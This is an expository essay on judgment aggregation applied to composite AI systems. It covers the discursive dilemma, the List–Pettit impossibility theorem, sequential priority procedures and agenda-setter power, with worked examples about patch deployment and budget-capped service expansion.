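# Path dependence and agenda-setter power when the judgments of AI components are combined in sequence

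## Why a group of AI components can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that studies how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to linked questions into one set of answers. In the 1980s and 1990s, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager observed what became the field's best-known problem: a panel of judges can reach opposite verdicts from the same opinions, depending on whether it counts votes on the verdict or on the reasons for it. A group can avoid contradicting itself by settling its questions one at a time and letting earlier answers bind later ones, but then its decisions may depend on the order of the questions. Theorists call this path dependence, and they call whoever determines the order the agenda-setter.

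Groups of AI models face the same difficulty. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) points out that cooperating artificial agents need common beliefs, common goals and a common plan, and offers judgment aggregation as a tool for reaching them. A system might have several language models, its components, work on one task and judge the same linked questions. One component, the planner, also splits the task into questions and decides when the system settles each one. The whole system is called the composite, and the components' combined judgments count as the composite's own.

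Before today's systems of language models, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could do what people had expected of a single superintelligent agent. He also noted that there is no standard way to merge the utilities of several agents (numerical measures of what each prefers) into one. Anyone who wants a single consistent set of decisions from such a collection therefore has to choose a rule for combining the services' outputs.

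### Judgments, profiles and constraints

In this theory, a judgment is a yes or a no to a proposition. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, distinguish judgments from credences, which are degrees of confidence. Someone can judge that rain is 70 per cent likely, but that is a full yes to a claim about probability, not a partial yes to the claim that it will rain. Language models generate text from probabilities, so the theory applies to them only after a prompt that demands a yes or a no, or a threshold on some score, has turned their graded output into a judgment. A component judges that P is false only if it accepts not-P; failing to accept P is not enough.

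An invented example will serve for the rest of the vocabulary. Three components maintain a company's payment software, and someone submits a patch for a known fault. The composite has to judge three propositions:

- P: the patch repairs the fault.
- Q: the patch leaves everything else working.
- R: the patch is to be deployed.

The company's policy is to deploy a patch if and only if it repairs the fault and leaves everything else working, so R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. A link like this, which rules out some combinations of answers, is called a constraint. Some constraints are logical and others are practical, as when a budget covers either of two purchases but not both. The profile is the list of every component's judgments on every question. The composite's initial judgment on a question is the answer it would give if it considered that question alone. Here, the initial judgment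 is the majority answer.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the three components judge as follows.

| | P: repairs the fault | Q: leaves the rest working | R: is to be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Component 2 | yes | no | no |
| Component 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each component's judgments follow the policy. Component 1 judges the patch good and favors deploying it, while the other two each find one defect and favor holding it back. The majority row still violates the policy, because the composite accepts both that the patch works and that it is harmless but rejects deploying it. This is the discursive dilemma, known in law as the doctrinal paradox. In the legal version, P is the claim that a valid contract existed, Q that the defendant breached it, and R that the defendant is liable.

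The judges in such a case can all agree about the law and still contradict themselves as a group. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit (2004) add the legal rule as a fourth proposition to vote on, and all three judges accept it. The majority judgments then contradict one another, even though each judge is consistent. This happens because the majorities consist of different members. In the table, components 1 and 2 accept P, components 1 and 3 accept Q, and only component 1 accepts both. If most of the components had each accepted both premises, they would also have accepted R, and there would have been no conflict.

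A composite can remove the contradiction by using premise-based decision. It takes the majority's answers on P and Q, infers R from them, and ignores the votes on R, so it deploys the patch. Under conclusion-based decision, it counts only the votes on R, so the same profile leads it to hold the patch back.

Conclusion-based decision creates another problem if the composite must also give reasons. Having refused to deploy, it cannot go on accepting both P and Q, so it has to overrule the majority on one of them. List and Pettit mention reasoning back from a rejected conclusion to a rejected premise as a perfectly good way to restore consistency. But the votes on P and Q are both two to one, so the tallies give no basis for choosing which premise to reject. The composite could log "held back because the patch does not repair the fault" or "held back because it breaks something else", and either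 entry would fit the votes equally well. Anyone who later relied on the log would draw quite different lessons depending on which entry it contained.

Deciding by premises can lead a group much further from what its members want. List and Pettit describe employees who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They have agreed that the sacrifice is right if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each point has the support of two of the three, so a group that follows the majority on each premise will adopt a measure that all its members reject.

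This problem can get worse with more components and conditions. If an action must meet ten conditions and each of ten components doubts a different one, every condition has 90 per cent support, but no component supports the action. High agreement on each question is therefore weak protection against contradiction when a task breaks down into many questions.

The dilemma also arises when any one of several reasons is enough to support a conclusion, a case List and Pettit mention in passing. Suppose a composite is to raise an alarm if it finds either of two intrusions. One component detects only the first, another detects only the second, and a third detects neither. Each intrusion is then rejected by two of the three components, but two of the three also judge that the alarm should be raised.

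### The impossibility result

List and Pettit proved that a large class of alternatives to majority voting also fails to guarantee output that meets the standards they assume of each member. The output must be complete, so that the group accepts either a proposition or its negation on every question. It must be consistent, so that the group never accepts both. It must also be deductively closed, so that the group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from what it already accepts.

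They then set three conditions on the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for every possible profile of members whose own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity requires it to give the same result if the members swap their sets of judgments, so no member's opinion has special weight. Systematicity requires the group's answer on each proposition to depend only on the members' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no procedure meets all three conditions and always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. It holds for any group of two or more whenever the propositions include P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

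The proof can be followed on the table above, with "P and Q" in place of R. Two components accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity requires equal numbers to be treated equally, so the composite must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it did not accept. Adding pairs of members, one that accepts both premises and one that rejects both, extends the pattern to larger odd-numbered groups. In an even-numbered group, an equal split over "P and Q" is enough to cause the problem, because the proposition and its negation then have the same number of supporters and the composite must accept both or neither.

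This argument applies equally to rules other than majority voting, including rules that require two thirds or unanimity, and even a rule that sides with the minority.

The designer of an AI composite must therefore choose which condition to relax. List and Pettit think universal domain is hard to contest, because a procedure should work whatever opinions it receives. They find anonymity compelling for people, but the case for it is weaker in software, where no component has a claim to an equal say and a designer may have good evidence that one model is more reliable than another. Slightly unequal weights do not help, however. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, any two components still outvote the third, so the results in the table stay the same. Letting one component decide everything does restore consistency, but it makes the other components' judgments irrelevant, which defeats the purpose of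 asking several models.

A composite could also give up completeness by accepting only what all its components accept and leaving the remaining questions open. List and Pettit warn that a group with such a rule would get nothing done in most situations. A composite deciding whether to deploy a patch cannot leave the question open in practice, because doing nothing means not deploying it.

The remaining option is to relax systematicity, which List and Pettit call demanding. Premise-based decision does this because the group derives the conclusion instead of voting on it, and deciding questions in a fixed order does it more generally. Someone must then determine which propositions come first, but List and Pettit find no independent way to distinguish premises from conclusions. One person may think the group should obviously judge the conditions for an action and derive the action from them,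 while another may find the action easier to judge than any of the conditions and would revise the conditions to fit. List and Pettit's preferred remedy therefore works well only where the members agree on which propositions have priority.

### From judgments to goals

The propositions on a composite's list can be about goals as well as facts. In the example, R is the proposition that something is to be pursued, and a composite can accept or reject it like any other. Goals can also constrain one another. List and Pettit imagine a political party that resolves by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it asks in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier resolutions bear on the answer, regardless of how the members would have answered the question on its own.

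The same problem can arise when components rank goals. Suppose one component ranks three goals x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, the classic problem of voting theory. List and Pettit show that treating "x is better than y" as a proposition to accept or reject turns the paradox into a problem about judgments.

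Accepting the sentence "the patch is to be deployed" is not the same as having a goal. The account of group agents in List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) explains what more is needed. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes the book's conception of agency as functional and as covering companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives the conditions for agency in a form that also suits machines. An agent need not be conscious, but it must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of what it would like, guided by how it represents things as being.

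By that standard, the composite's acceptance of R counts as a goal if it reliably leads to deployment, guided by what the composite accepts about the patch. If the output is only a memo that an engineer may or may not read, there is little basis for calling its acceptance of R a goal. The standard also explains why contradiction matters: a composite that accepts P, Q and the policy but rejects R has no settled aim concerning the patch, and whether it deploys will depend on which of the conflicting entries is read by the program that carries out its decisions.

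A group's goal may be more than shorthand for its members' goals, so "the firm wants higher profits" may not just mean that its managers want them. List argues that the best social-scientific explanations treat some organisations as agents in their own right, which gives a provisional reason to believe that they are. The discursive dilemma offers more direct support. When the employees' company adopts the pay sacrifice, no employee favours it, so the company's decision cannot be shorthand for anyone's attitude to that proposal. List likewise concludes from the impossibility results that members' attitudes taken together may determine what the group thinks, even if the group's view on a given question is not a function of their views on that question.

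List adds that he has no comparable theorem about an AI system and the people who build it, because designers and operators influence the system's attitudes from outside, whereas the members of a group make up the group. A composite AI system is like a group in this respect, because it is made up of its components. Their judgments and the procedure for combining them determine what it accepts, and the theorem applies to them directly. Its human designers are outside it, though they may have chosen the procedure, which is one reason it is hard to say who sets its goals.

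Drexler would object to describing many systems of AI services as a single agent. He calls the case for treating any system of rational agents as one agent extraordinarily weak, and observes that a client can choose between competing services but not between the parts of a single agent. His objection is sound when applied to ascribing goals to a marketplace of models. It has less force against a composite that passes every judgment through one procedure and acts on a single set of answers, because its designers have removed the option of dealing with the components separately.

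## Settling questions one at a time, with earlier answers binding

A composite can avoid the contradictions of the discursive dilemma by settling its questions in a fixed order and letting each answer limit later ones, a method called the sequential priority procedure. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gave the first formal analysis of it and called it "priority-to-the-past". Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, calls it the "sequential-priority rule". List's paper first circulated as a working paper, and the version in the *American Political Science Review*, List (2004), keeps its title and main results.

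### The procedure

The procedure needs a profile, an order for the questions, and a rule that turns the votes on a question into an initial judgment, such as majority voting. The constraints hold from the start. The profile also stays fixed, so no component changes its judgments in response to what the composite has already decided. The composite then works as follows.

1. Take the next question in the order, and call its proposition φ.
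2. Check whether the answers accepted so far, together with the constraints, imply φ or imply not-φ. If they imply one of these, accept it, whatever the votes on φ.
3. If they imply neither, follow the initial judgment on φ.
4. Keep the answer permanently, and return to step 1 until no question remains.

Let A(t) be the set of propositions the composite has accepted after t questions, with A(0) empty. If A(t−1) implies φ, the composite adds φ to form A(t). If A(t−1) implies not-φ, it adds not-φ. Otherwise the initial judgment determines what it adds.

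The composite's answers are always consistent, meaning that they could all be true at once, provided the constraints can all hold together. Before the first question it has accepted nothing, so it cannot have contradicted itself. Now suppose its answers are consistent when it reaches a later question, φ. If they imply φ, then φ is true whenever they are, so adding it creates no contradiction, and the same holds for not-φ. If they imply neither, they are consistent with both, so the composite can follow the votes in either direction.

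Peleg and Zamir (2017), in *Sequential aggregation of judgments*, state the procedure in this question-by-question form, with majority voting and a tie-breaking rule, so the result is complete as well as consistent. List's more general version gives each proposition and its negation separate places in the order, so a composite can finish without accepting either P or not-P. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, also let each proposition have its own threshold, so that a drastic action can need more votes than a routine one. Their results are complete if each proposition is next to its negation in the order and the two thresholds add up to at most one more than the number of components. Majority voting among three components meets the threshold condition because both thresholds are two, which add up to four.

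Step 2, the consistency check, can take most of the computing effort. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, apply Peleg and Zamir's procedure to judgments about what must or may be the case, and they call this check the bottleneck. In their setting, they can reduce it to a small problem about whether some sets jointly cover another. A composite with a long list of loosely worded constraints may have no such shortcut. The procedure guarantees consistency only if the check is correct, so a composite that overlooks an implication can still contradict itself.

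List reads the order as one of either time or priority, where the propositions that come first are weightier or serve as premises for the rest. He thinks the procedure is most plausible when the order expresses such a priority, or when something outside the procedure makes earlier decisions hard to undo: a legal precedent, a promise that the group would lose credibility by breaking, or the losses that a reversal would cause. He also mentions "priority-to-the-present", in which the group keeps its initial judgment on the new question and revises its earlier answers to fit. That would suit a composite that has not yet acted on anything, but not one that has already signed a contract because of an earlier answer.

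### Two orders, two results

List illustrates the procedure with a government budget, a case he adapted from Pettit. The example below is a constructed AI version of it. A composite with three components plans the expansion of a service under a spending cap, and the letters P, Q and R now stand for new propositions:

- P: the service is to be extended to hospitals.
- Q: the service is to be extended to schools.
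- R: the service is to be extended to households.
- S: the composite is to exceed the spending cap.

The money under the cap covers any two extensions but not all three, so accepting P, Q and R together requires accepting S. The components judge as follows.

| | P: hospitals | Q: schools | R: households | S: exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Component 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
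| Component 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each component's answers are consistent, since they favor two extensions and staying under the cap. The majority answers are inconsistent because together they favor three extensions on a budget for two. The composite can make the answers consistent with the sequential priority procedure, but it has to choose the order of the questions.

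| Step | Order S, P, Q, R | Order P, Q, R, S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S: no, by 3 votes to 0 | P: yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 2 | P: yes, by 2 votes to 1 | Q: yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 3 | Q: yes, by 2 votes to 1 | R: yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 4 | R: no, because of the earlier answers (the vote was 2 to 1 for yes) | S: yes, because of the earlier answers (the vote was 3 to 0 for no) |

The composite leaves out the households if the cap comes first, but if the cap comes last it extends the service to everyone and overspends, although every component voted against overspending. The components' judgments, the voting rule and the constraint are the same in both runs. An agenda-setter who knows the votes can therefore get the households included by moving the cap question from first to last.

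The two results also differ in how many of the components' twelve votes they match. Starting with the cap gives a result that matches eight, including all of component 1's votes, while ending with the cap gives one that matches six. The procedure does not favour the closer match, because step 2 ignores how many votes an implication overrides.

Both runs treat the budget constraint as given. If the composite instead considered the constraint as a fifth proposition, after accepting P, Q and R and rejecting S, it would have to reject the constraint, even though all three components accept it. It would then have concluded that money for two extensions pays for three. Designers therefore have good reason to fix such facts before the first question.

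Dietrich and List give an example in which a group draws an equally odd conclusion about a matter of fact. A three-member government judges whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. The majority denies that there are weapons, favours action, and accepts the principle. If the government considers the weapons first and then the principle, it decides against action. If it decides on action first and then accepts the principle, it infers from these two decisions that the country has the weapons, and the majority's opinion that there are none has no effect.

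The patch example of the discursive dilemma has the same feature. Peleg and Zamir work through the legal version in several orders, and their results apply directly here. If the composite judges both conditions before it judges deployment, it deploys the patch. In every other order, it holds the patch back and rejects whichever condition comes last. The order alone therefore determines which defect the composite logs, and an engineer could not tell this from the log.

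### Weak and strong path dependence

List defines two degrees of dependence on the order, for fixed initial judgments. The result is weakly path dependent if at least two orders give different sets of accepted propositions. It is strongly path dependent if, for some proposition φ, the composite accepts φ in one order and not-φ in another. The service example is strongly path dependent because the composite accepts S in one order and not-S in the other.

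Strong path dependence implies weak path dependence. The converse holds when the result is complete in every order, meaning that the composite always answers each question yes or no, because two complete results can differ only if one contains a yes where the other contains a no.

Weak dependence without strong dependence arises when the composite can leave questions open. Suppose four components judge the patch, and the composite accepts a proposition only if at least three of them accept it. Two components think the patch repairs the fault, leaves the rest working and should be deployed. A third doubts only that it repairs the fault, and a fourth doubts only that it leaves the rest working, so both oppose deployment. Each condition has three supporters, while deployment has two supporters and two opponents. If the composite considers the conditions first, it accepts both and must then accept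 deployment, which they jointly imply. If it considers deployment first, it leaves the question open because neither side has three votes. It then accepts both conditions but does not return to deployment. The order therefore determines whether the composite accepts deployment or leaves the question open, but no order leads it to decide against deployment.

### When the order can make a difference

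List proved exactly which initial judgments allow the order to matter. His first three theorems do not depend on where the initial judgments come from, so they apply to majority voting, to any other voting rule, and to a single person.

Under Theorem 1, strong path dependence, where one order leads to φ and another to not-φ, occurs if and only if the propositions that the composite initially accepts include two consistent subsets, one implying φ and the other implying not-φ.

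The proof depends on the fact that some order leads the composite to accept φ exactly when some consistent subset of its initial judgments implies φ. Suppose there is such a subset, and the order starts with its members, followed immediately by φ. The composite initially accepts each member, and because the subset is consistent, accepting some members never rules out another, so it keeps them all. These earlier answers imply φ, so the composite accepts φ even if every component voted against it.

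Conversely, suppose the composite accepts φ in some order. If it did so because φ was its initial judgment, then φ by itself is the required subset. Otherwise, its earlier answers implied φ. Tracing back any of those answers that followed from still earlier ones leads to initial judgments that the composite accepted. These judgments imply φ, and they are consistent because the composite accepted them all in one run. Applying this fact to both φ and not-φ gives the theorem.

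In the service example, the composite initially accepts P, Q, R and not-S. It accepts R if it settles R first, but rejects R if it settles P, Q and S first, because P, Q and not-S together imply not-R. The order therefore determines whether households get the service. Similarly, the composite rejects S if it settles S first, but accepts S if it settles P, Q and R first, because together they imply S. The same reasoning applies to hospitals and schools, so the order can change the answer to each of the four questions. If the list also contained an unconnected question, such as whether to publish a monthly report, the order could not change the answer to it.

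An inconsistent set of initial judgments always contains at least one proposition that the composite accepts under one order and rejects under another. To find one, List takes a consistent group of the judgments to which no other can be added without contradiction. The group therefore implies the negation of any judgment left out. The composite accepts that negation if it considers the group first, but accepts the omitted judgment if it considers that judgment first.

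Theorem 2 gives a more convenient test for composites that have exactly one initial answer to every question, as they do under majority voting with an odd number of components. For these composites, the order of the questions can determine whether φ or not-φ is finally accepted if and only if deductive closure fails for one of the two, meaning that the composite initially accepts propositions that imply it but does not initially accept it. In the service example, the composite accepts P, Q and R, which imply S, but does not accept S. Anyone who has the initial judgments can look for such a failure instead of trying every order, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten questions.

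Theorem 3 covers initial judgments that are consistent with one another but may be incomplete. Theorem 1 rules out strong path dependence in this case. Weak path dependence, in which one order leads the composite to accept φ and another does not, occurs if and only if deductive closure fails for φ. The four components judging the patch are an example, because their composite initially accepts both conditions for deployment but has no judgment on deployment itself.

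A lemma in List's appendix implies that if every order gives the same result, that result is the set of initial judgments. This is because any proposition can come first in some order, when no earlier answers can override the vote on it. So whenever the sequential priority procedure overrides a vote, another order would have let that vote stand. The way the procedure repairs a contradiction therefore always depends on the order, and a designer who sees the composite override its components' majority knows that the order affected the outcome.

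### A single reasoner can depend on the order too

None of these three theorems requires a group, and List's first example has only one person in it. This person is initially disposed to accept each of five propositions:

- P: school-leavers should be free to choose what to do with their lives.
- Q: making national service compulsory lowers crime among the young.
- R: it is justifiable to make national service compulsory.
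- If P, then not-R: if school-leavers should have this freedom, making national service compulsory cannot be justified.
- If Q, then R: if national service reduces crime among the young, it is justifiable.

Suppose the person starts with freedom. They accept P and then the link from P to not-R, so they must reject R, the proposition that national service is justifiable. They next accept that national service reduces crime. They must then reject the last proposition, that reducing crime would justify national service, because they already believe that the service reduces crime and is not justifiable.

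Now suppose they start with crime. They accept Q and the link from Q to R, and so they accept that national service is justifiable. They also accept that young people's freedom would rule it out. When they reach P, they must deny that school-leavers should have this freedom.

Both lines of thought start from claims the person finds plausible and use only valid inferences. The person's judgments are inconsistent because P and its link imply that national service is unjustifiable, while Q and its link imply that it is justifiable. This inconsistency is easy to miss because the person does not hold any proposition together with its negation. Theorem 1 applies, and someone who controls the order of discussion can lead this person to either conclusion without telling them anything new.

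Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this model to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They discuss an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die, and 78 per cent chose the gamble.

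On Gold and List's account, a framing effect occurs when a person's decision is path dependent and different descriptions lead them to consider the relevant propositions in different orders. For example, talk of saving people might first bring to mind that it is wrong to gamble with lives one could save for certain, while talk of deaths might first bring to mind that it is wrong to accept certain deaths when there is a chance of preventing them. A person inclined to accept both principles would then settle the matter using whichever came to mind first, before considering the other.

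The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The percentages record what people chose, not which propositions they considered or in what order. They also come from two separate groups, so they do not show that any one person was disposed to accept conflicting principles. The psychologists themselves explain the result by saying that people treat losses and gains differently, and showing that the model explains more than that would still require evidence about the order of thought. The logical half of the account does not depend on such evidence. Anyone who reasons by the procedure from inconsistent dispositions can reach opposite conclusions, and that would include a single language model that answers a series of linked questions and is bound by its earlier answers.

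The obvious remedy for a single reasoner is to make the initial judgments coherent. A person who sees the conflict over national service can reconsider the five propositions before arguing from any of them. List observes that a group has no such general remedy, because its initial judgments can be inconsistent even when every member's are coherent. This is the case in the service example, where each of the three components already has coherent judgments.

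### Why no voting rule removes the problem

List's Theorem 5 shows that replacing majority voting with another voting rule does not help as long as four conditions hold. These conditions closely follow those of List and Pettit's impossibility theorem.

- Universal domain: every profile of coherent components is allowed.
- Anonymity: the components have equal weight.
- Completeness: the sequential procedure ends with a yes or a no on every question.
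- Systematicity: the composite forms its initial judgments by the same voting rule on every question.

Under these conditions, every voting rule gives a result that depends on the order for at least one profile. The theorem covers the same groups and sets of propositions as List and Pettit's, and List adds that other logical links between propositions would give similar results.

The proof relies mostly on List and Pettit's earlier impossibility theorem. If some voting rule made the order irrelevant for every profile, then by List's lemma the procedure would always return the initial judgments unchanged. Since the procedure's results are consistent, and complete by assumption, the initial judgments would have to be complete and consistent for every profile. But the theorem rules out any voting rule that treats members and propositions equally and always produces such judgments. So for at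 least one profile the initial judgments must be incomplete or inconsistent, and for that profile the order matters.

The requirement of a single voting rule is easy to overlook because List builds it into his definition of an aggregation function and names only the other three requirements as conditions of the theorem. It requires that the collective judgment on a proposition depend only on people's judgments on that proposition, which Dietrich calls the classical independence axiom, and that the same rule apply to every proposition.

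Peleg and Zamir attribute List's mostly negative conclusions to the independence requirement. They replace it with a weaker one, which lets the group's judgment on an issue depend on its members' judgments on other relevant issues, and show that the sequential procedure satisfies this and several other attractive requirements. Their result does not contradict Theorem 5, because they assume that the order is given, as when issues reach a parliament or a cabinet one after another, and they stress that different orders amount to different procedures. They defend using the procedure once there is an order, but a composite whose planner can rearrange the questions at will has no such fixed order.

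Theorem 5 shows only that, under each voting rule meeting its conditions, the order of the questions can change the result for at least one profile. Dietrich and List call any such rule path dependent, but a composite might use one for years without encountering a profile where the order matters. In the service example, changing one answer removes the problem. If component 3 had opposed the extension to households, the majority would have favoured hospitals and schools, rejected households and kept to the cap. These answers are consistent, so the composite would reach them in every order.

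For some lists of questions, the order can never matter. Dietrich and List show that, with majority voting among an odd number of three or more components, the order is irrelevant whatever the components' judgments if and only if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of answers that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one of them is dropped. In the service example, P, Q, R and not-S form such a set of four. If the only links were of the form "extending the service to hospitals requires a security review", the largest such set would be a pair: yes to the hospitals and no to the review. Majorities could not accept both answers, because any two majorities share at least one component, and that component would have to contradict itself. Three majorities need not all share a component, so conflicts among three or more answers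 can survive even when every component is coherent.

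## How many different results the order can produce

If three or more answers on a list can conflict, there is a profile for which the composite's result depends on the order. The reachable set contains every result that some order of the questions would produce from a given profile. It is a better guide to how much the result can vary than the number of possible orders, because many orders lead to the same answers. In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) showed that, under majority voting, one can find the reachable set without trying any orders.

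### Which results are reachable

A view here is a complete and consistent set of answers. If every question has a majority for yes or for no, as it must when the number of components is odd, then according to the theorem a view is reachable if and only if no other view agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more.

The first half of the proof shows that if the composite reaches view x under some order, no view can agree with the majority everywhere x does and somewhere else too. Let y be any view that agrees with the majority wherever x does, and take the questions in the order that produced x. On the first question, x contains the majority answer because no earlier answers can override it, so y contains it too. Now suppose x and y match up to some later question. If x follows the majority there, so does y. If x departs from the majority, the majority answer must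 have contradicted the earlier answers. Since y is consistent and contains the same earlier answers, it must depart as well. The two views therefore match on every question, so y agrees with the majority only where x does.

The other half starts with a view x that agrees with the majority on a set of questions M, where no view agrees with the majority on all of M and at least one other question. If the questions in M come first, the composite follows the majority on all of them, because x contains all these answers and is consistent. The final result then cannot agree with the majority on any other question, and neither can x. Since the only possible answers are yes and no, both give the minority answer to each remaining question, so the result is x. The order within M and the order of the remaining questions make no difference.

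If the majority answers are consistent, the reachable set contains one view, made up of those answers. Otherwise it contains at least three. Inconsistent majority answers include a minimal inconsistent set, which has at least three members because any two majorities share a component, so two majority answers can't contradict each other. For each member, there is an order in which the composite accepts all the others and then rejects that one. These results all differ, so there are at least as many results as members.

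Nehring and colleagues also use the theorem to defend majority rule. The political scientist William Riker had called majority rule "theoretically confused" when no option beats every other in a head-to-head vote. They reply that several views can then claim majority backing, since each agrees with the majority on as much as consistency allows. They do not claim this settles which view a group should adopt. An agenda-setter who fixes the order can choose any result in the reachable set. If historical accident fixes the order instead, the size of the set measures how much is left to accident.

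### Counting the results in the two examples

In the service example, any three of the four majority answers (yes to hospitals, schools and households, no to exceeding the cap) are consistent, but all four together are not. The composite therefore follows the majority on whichever three questions come first and departs from it on the last. The 24 orders give four results, with six orders leading to each.

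| Question settled last | P: hospitals | Q: schools | R: households | S: exceed the cap | Component with the same view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | no | yes | yes | no | Component 3 |
| Q | yes | no | yes | no | Component 2 |
| R | yes | yes | no | no | Component 1 |
| S | yes | yes | yes | yes | None |

In 18 of the 24 orders, the composite ends up with one component's complete view, and the order determines which component that is. In the other six, it ends up with a view that no component holds.

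The constraint allows 15 views, but no order produces 11 of them. For instance, no order leads the composite to serve only hospitals within the cap, because it could also serve schools and agree with the majority on one more question. Adding an unconnected question would raise the number of orders to 120 but leave the number of results at four.

The patch example of the discursive dilemma works the same way with three questions. Its six orders give three results, with two orders leading to each, and each result is the complete view of one component. The result is component 1's view if deployment comes last, component 2's if "leaves the rest working" comes last, and component 3's if "repairs the fault" comes last.

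The policy also permits a fourth view, in which the patch fails both conditions and is not deployed. No order leads the composite to reject both conditions, because it could accept either one and still hold the patch back.

### When an order can overrule a unanimous vote

In the service example, ending with the cap overrules a unanimous vote, but in the patch example no order does. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, traced this difference to the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. If that set has at most two members, the order never matters, as Dietrich and List also found. If it has three, the order can matter, but no order can overrule a unanimous judgment. If it has four or more, some order overrules a unanimous judgment for at least one profile.

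A single three-component profile shows why the order starts to matter when a minimal inconsistent set has three members, and why the composite can reject a unanimously accepted member once the set has four. Take a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members, and let each component reject a different one of the first three and accept all the rest. Each component is consistent, because dropping any one member removes the contradiction. Two of the three components accept each of the first three members, so a majority accepts every member of the set and the order matters. If there is a fourth member, the composite will reject it when it comes last, even though all three components accept it. The votes in the service example follow this pattern, with "do not exceed the cap" as the fourth member.

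With at most three members, by contrast, the composite can overrule a majority judgment only because two earlier majority judgments imply the opposite. Those two majorities share at least one component, which must also accept what the two judgments imply if it is consistent. So at least one component agrees with the composite when it overrules the majority, as component 1 does when the composite deploys the patch. Three majorities may have no component in common. In the service example, no component favours all three extensions, so every component can oppose the overspending that the extensions make necessary.

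Neither problem arises when the questions lie along a single scale. Suppose a composite sets a time limit by asking whether it should be at least one hour, at least two hours, and so on. The only constraint is that a longer minimum implies every shorter one, so the minimal inconsistent sets are pairs. The composite arrives at the median of the components' preferred limits whatever the order of the questions.

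When components rank four or more options, the order of comparison can lead the composite to contradict a judgment they all share. Nehring and colleagues give an example that fits three components ranking four repairs by urgency. One ranks them a, b, c, d, another b, c, d, a, and the third c, d, a, b. Suppose the composite first compares d with a, then a with b, then b with c. By votes of two to one, it puts d ahead of a, a ahead of b, and b ahead of c. It must then put d ahead of c, although all three components rank c ahead of d.

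The six pairs can be compared in 720 orders. These orders produce five of the 24 possible rankings, but some of the five result from far more orders than others.

| Final ranking | Orders that produce it | Majority judgments overruled |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, a | 348 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 116 | 2 |
| c, d, a, b | 116 | 2 |
| c, a, b, d | 96 | 2 |
| d, a, b, c | 44 | 3 |

Only the last ranking puts d ahead of c, so an order picked at random would overrule the unanimous judgment about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the service example. Nehring and colleagues leave open how likely this is in general. In this example, the most common result is also the ranking that overrules the fewest majority judgments, but fewer than half of the orders produce it.

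Grouping has the same weakness. Suppose three components judge which of four error reports, a, b, c and d, have the same cause. One groups a, b and c together and leaves d apart, another leaves a apart and groups b, c and d, and the third pairs a with b and c with d. Majorities link a to b, b to c, and c to d. If the composite decides these three pairs first, it must conclude that all four reports have the same cause, although every component judges that a and d have different causes.

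### Orders that protect unanimity

In the service example, an agenda-setter who knows the votes can settle the cap earlier to avoid overruling everyone. A designer who has to fix the order before the votes come in needs an order that never overrules everyone, whatever the votes are. Nehring and colleagues call a list of questions "designably unanimity consistent" if such an order exists.

For rankings it does. The composite compares one repair with all the others, then a second repair with all those that remain, and so on. Suppose every component puts c ahead of d, and the composite starts with a. Any component that puts d ahead of a must also put c ahead of a. So if a majority puts d ahead of a, a majority also puts c ahead of a, and the comparisons with a cannot put d ahead of c. They either put c ahead of d or leave both on the same side of a. The same reasoning applies to each later repair,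 until the composite compares c and d directly and follows the unanimous vote.

This protects unanimous judgments but does not remove path dependence. In the repairs example, starting with a gives the ranking c, d, a, b, while starting with b can give a, b, c, d. The composite ranks c ahead of d in both cases, but it begins work on repair c in the first and repair a in the second.

The service example has no such safe order. Settling the cap first protects the unanimous vote in the original profile but can fail to protect one in another profile. Suppose all three components want to serve households. One also wants to serve hospitals and schools and would exceed the cap to do so. The other two would keep to the cap, one by leaving out hospitals and the other by leaving out schools. If the composite takes the questions in the order S, P, Q, R, it keeps to the cap and accepts hospitals and schools,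 each by two votes to one. It must then refuse the households that every component wanted to serve. Whichever question comes last, the same construction gives a profile in which the composite overrules a unanimous vote on that question.

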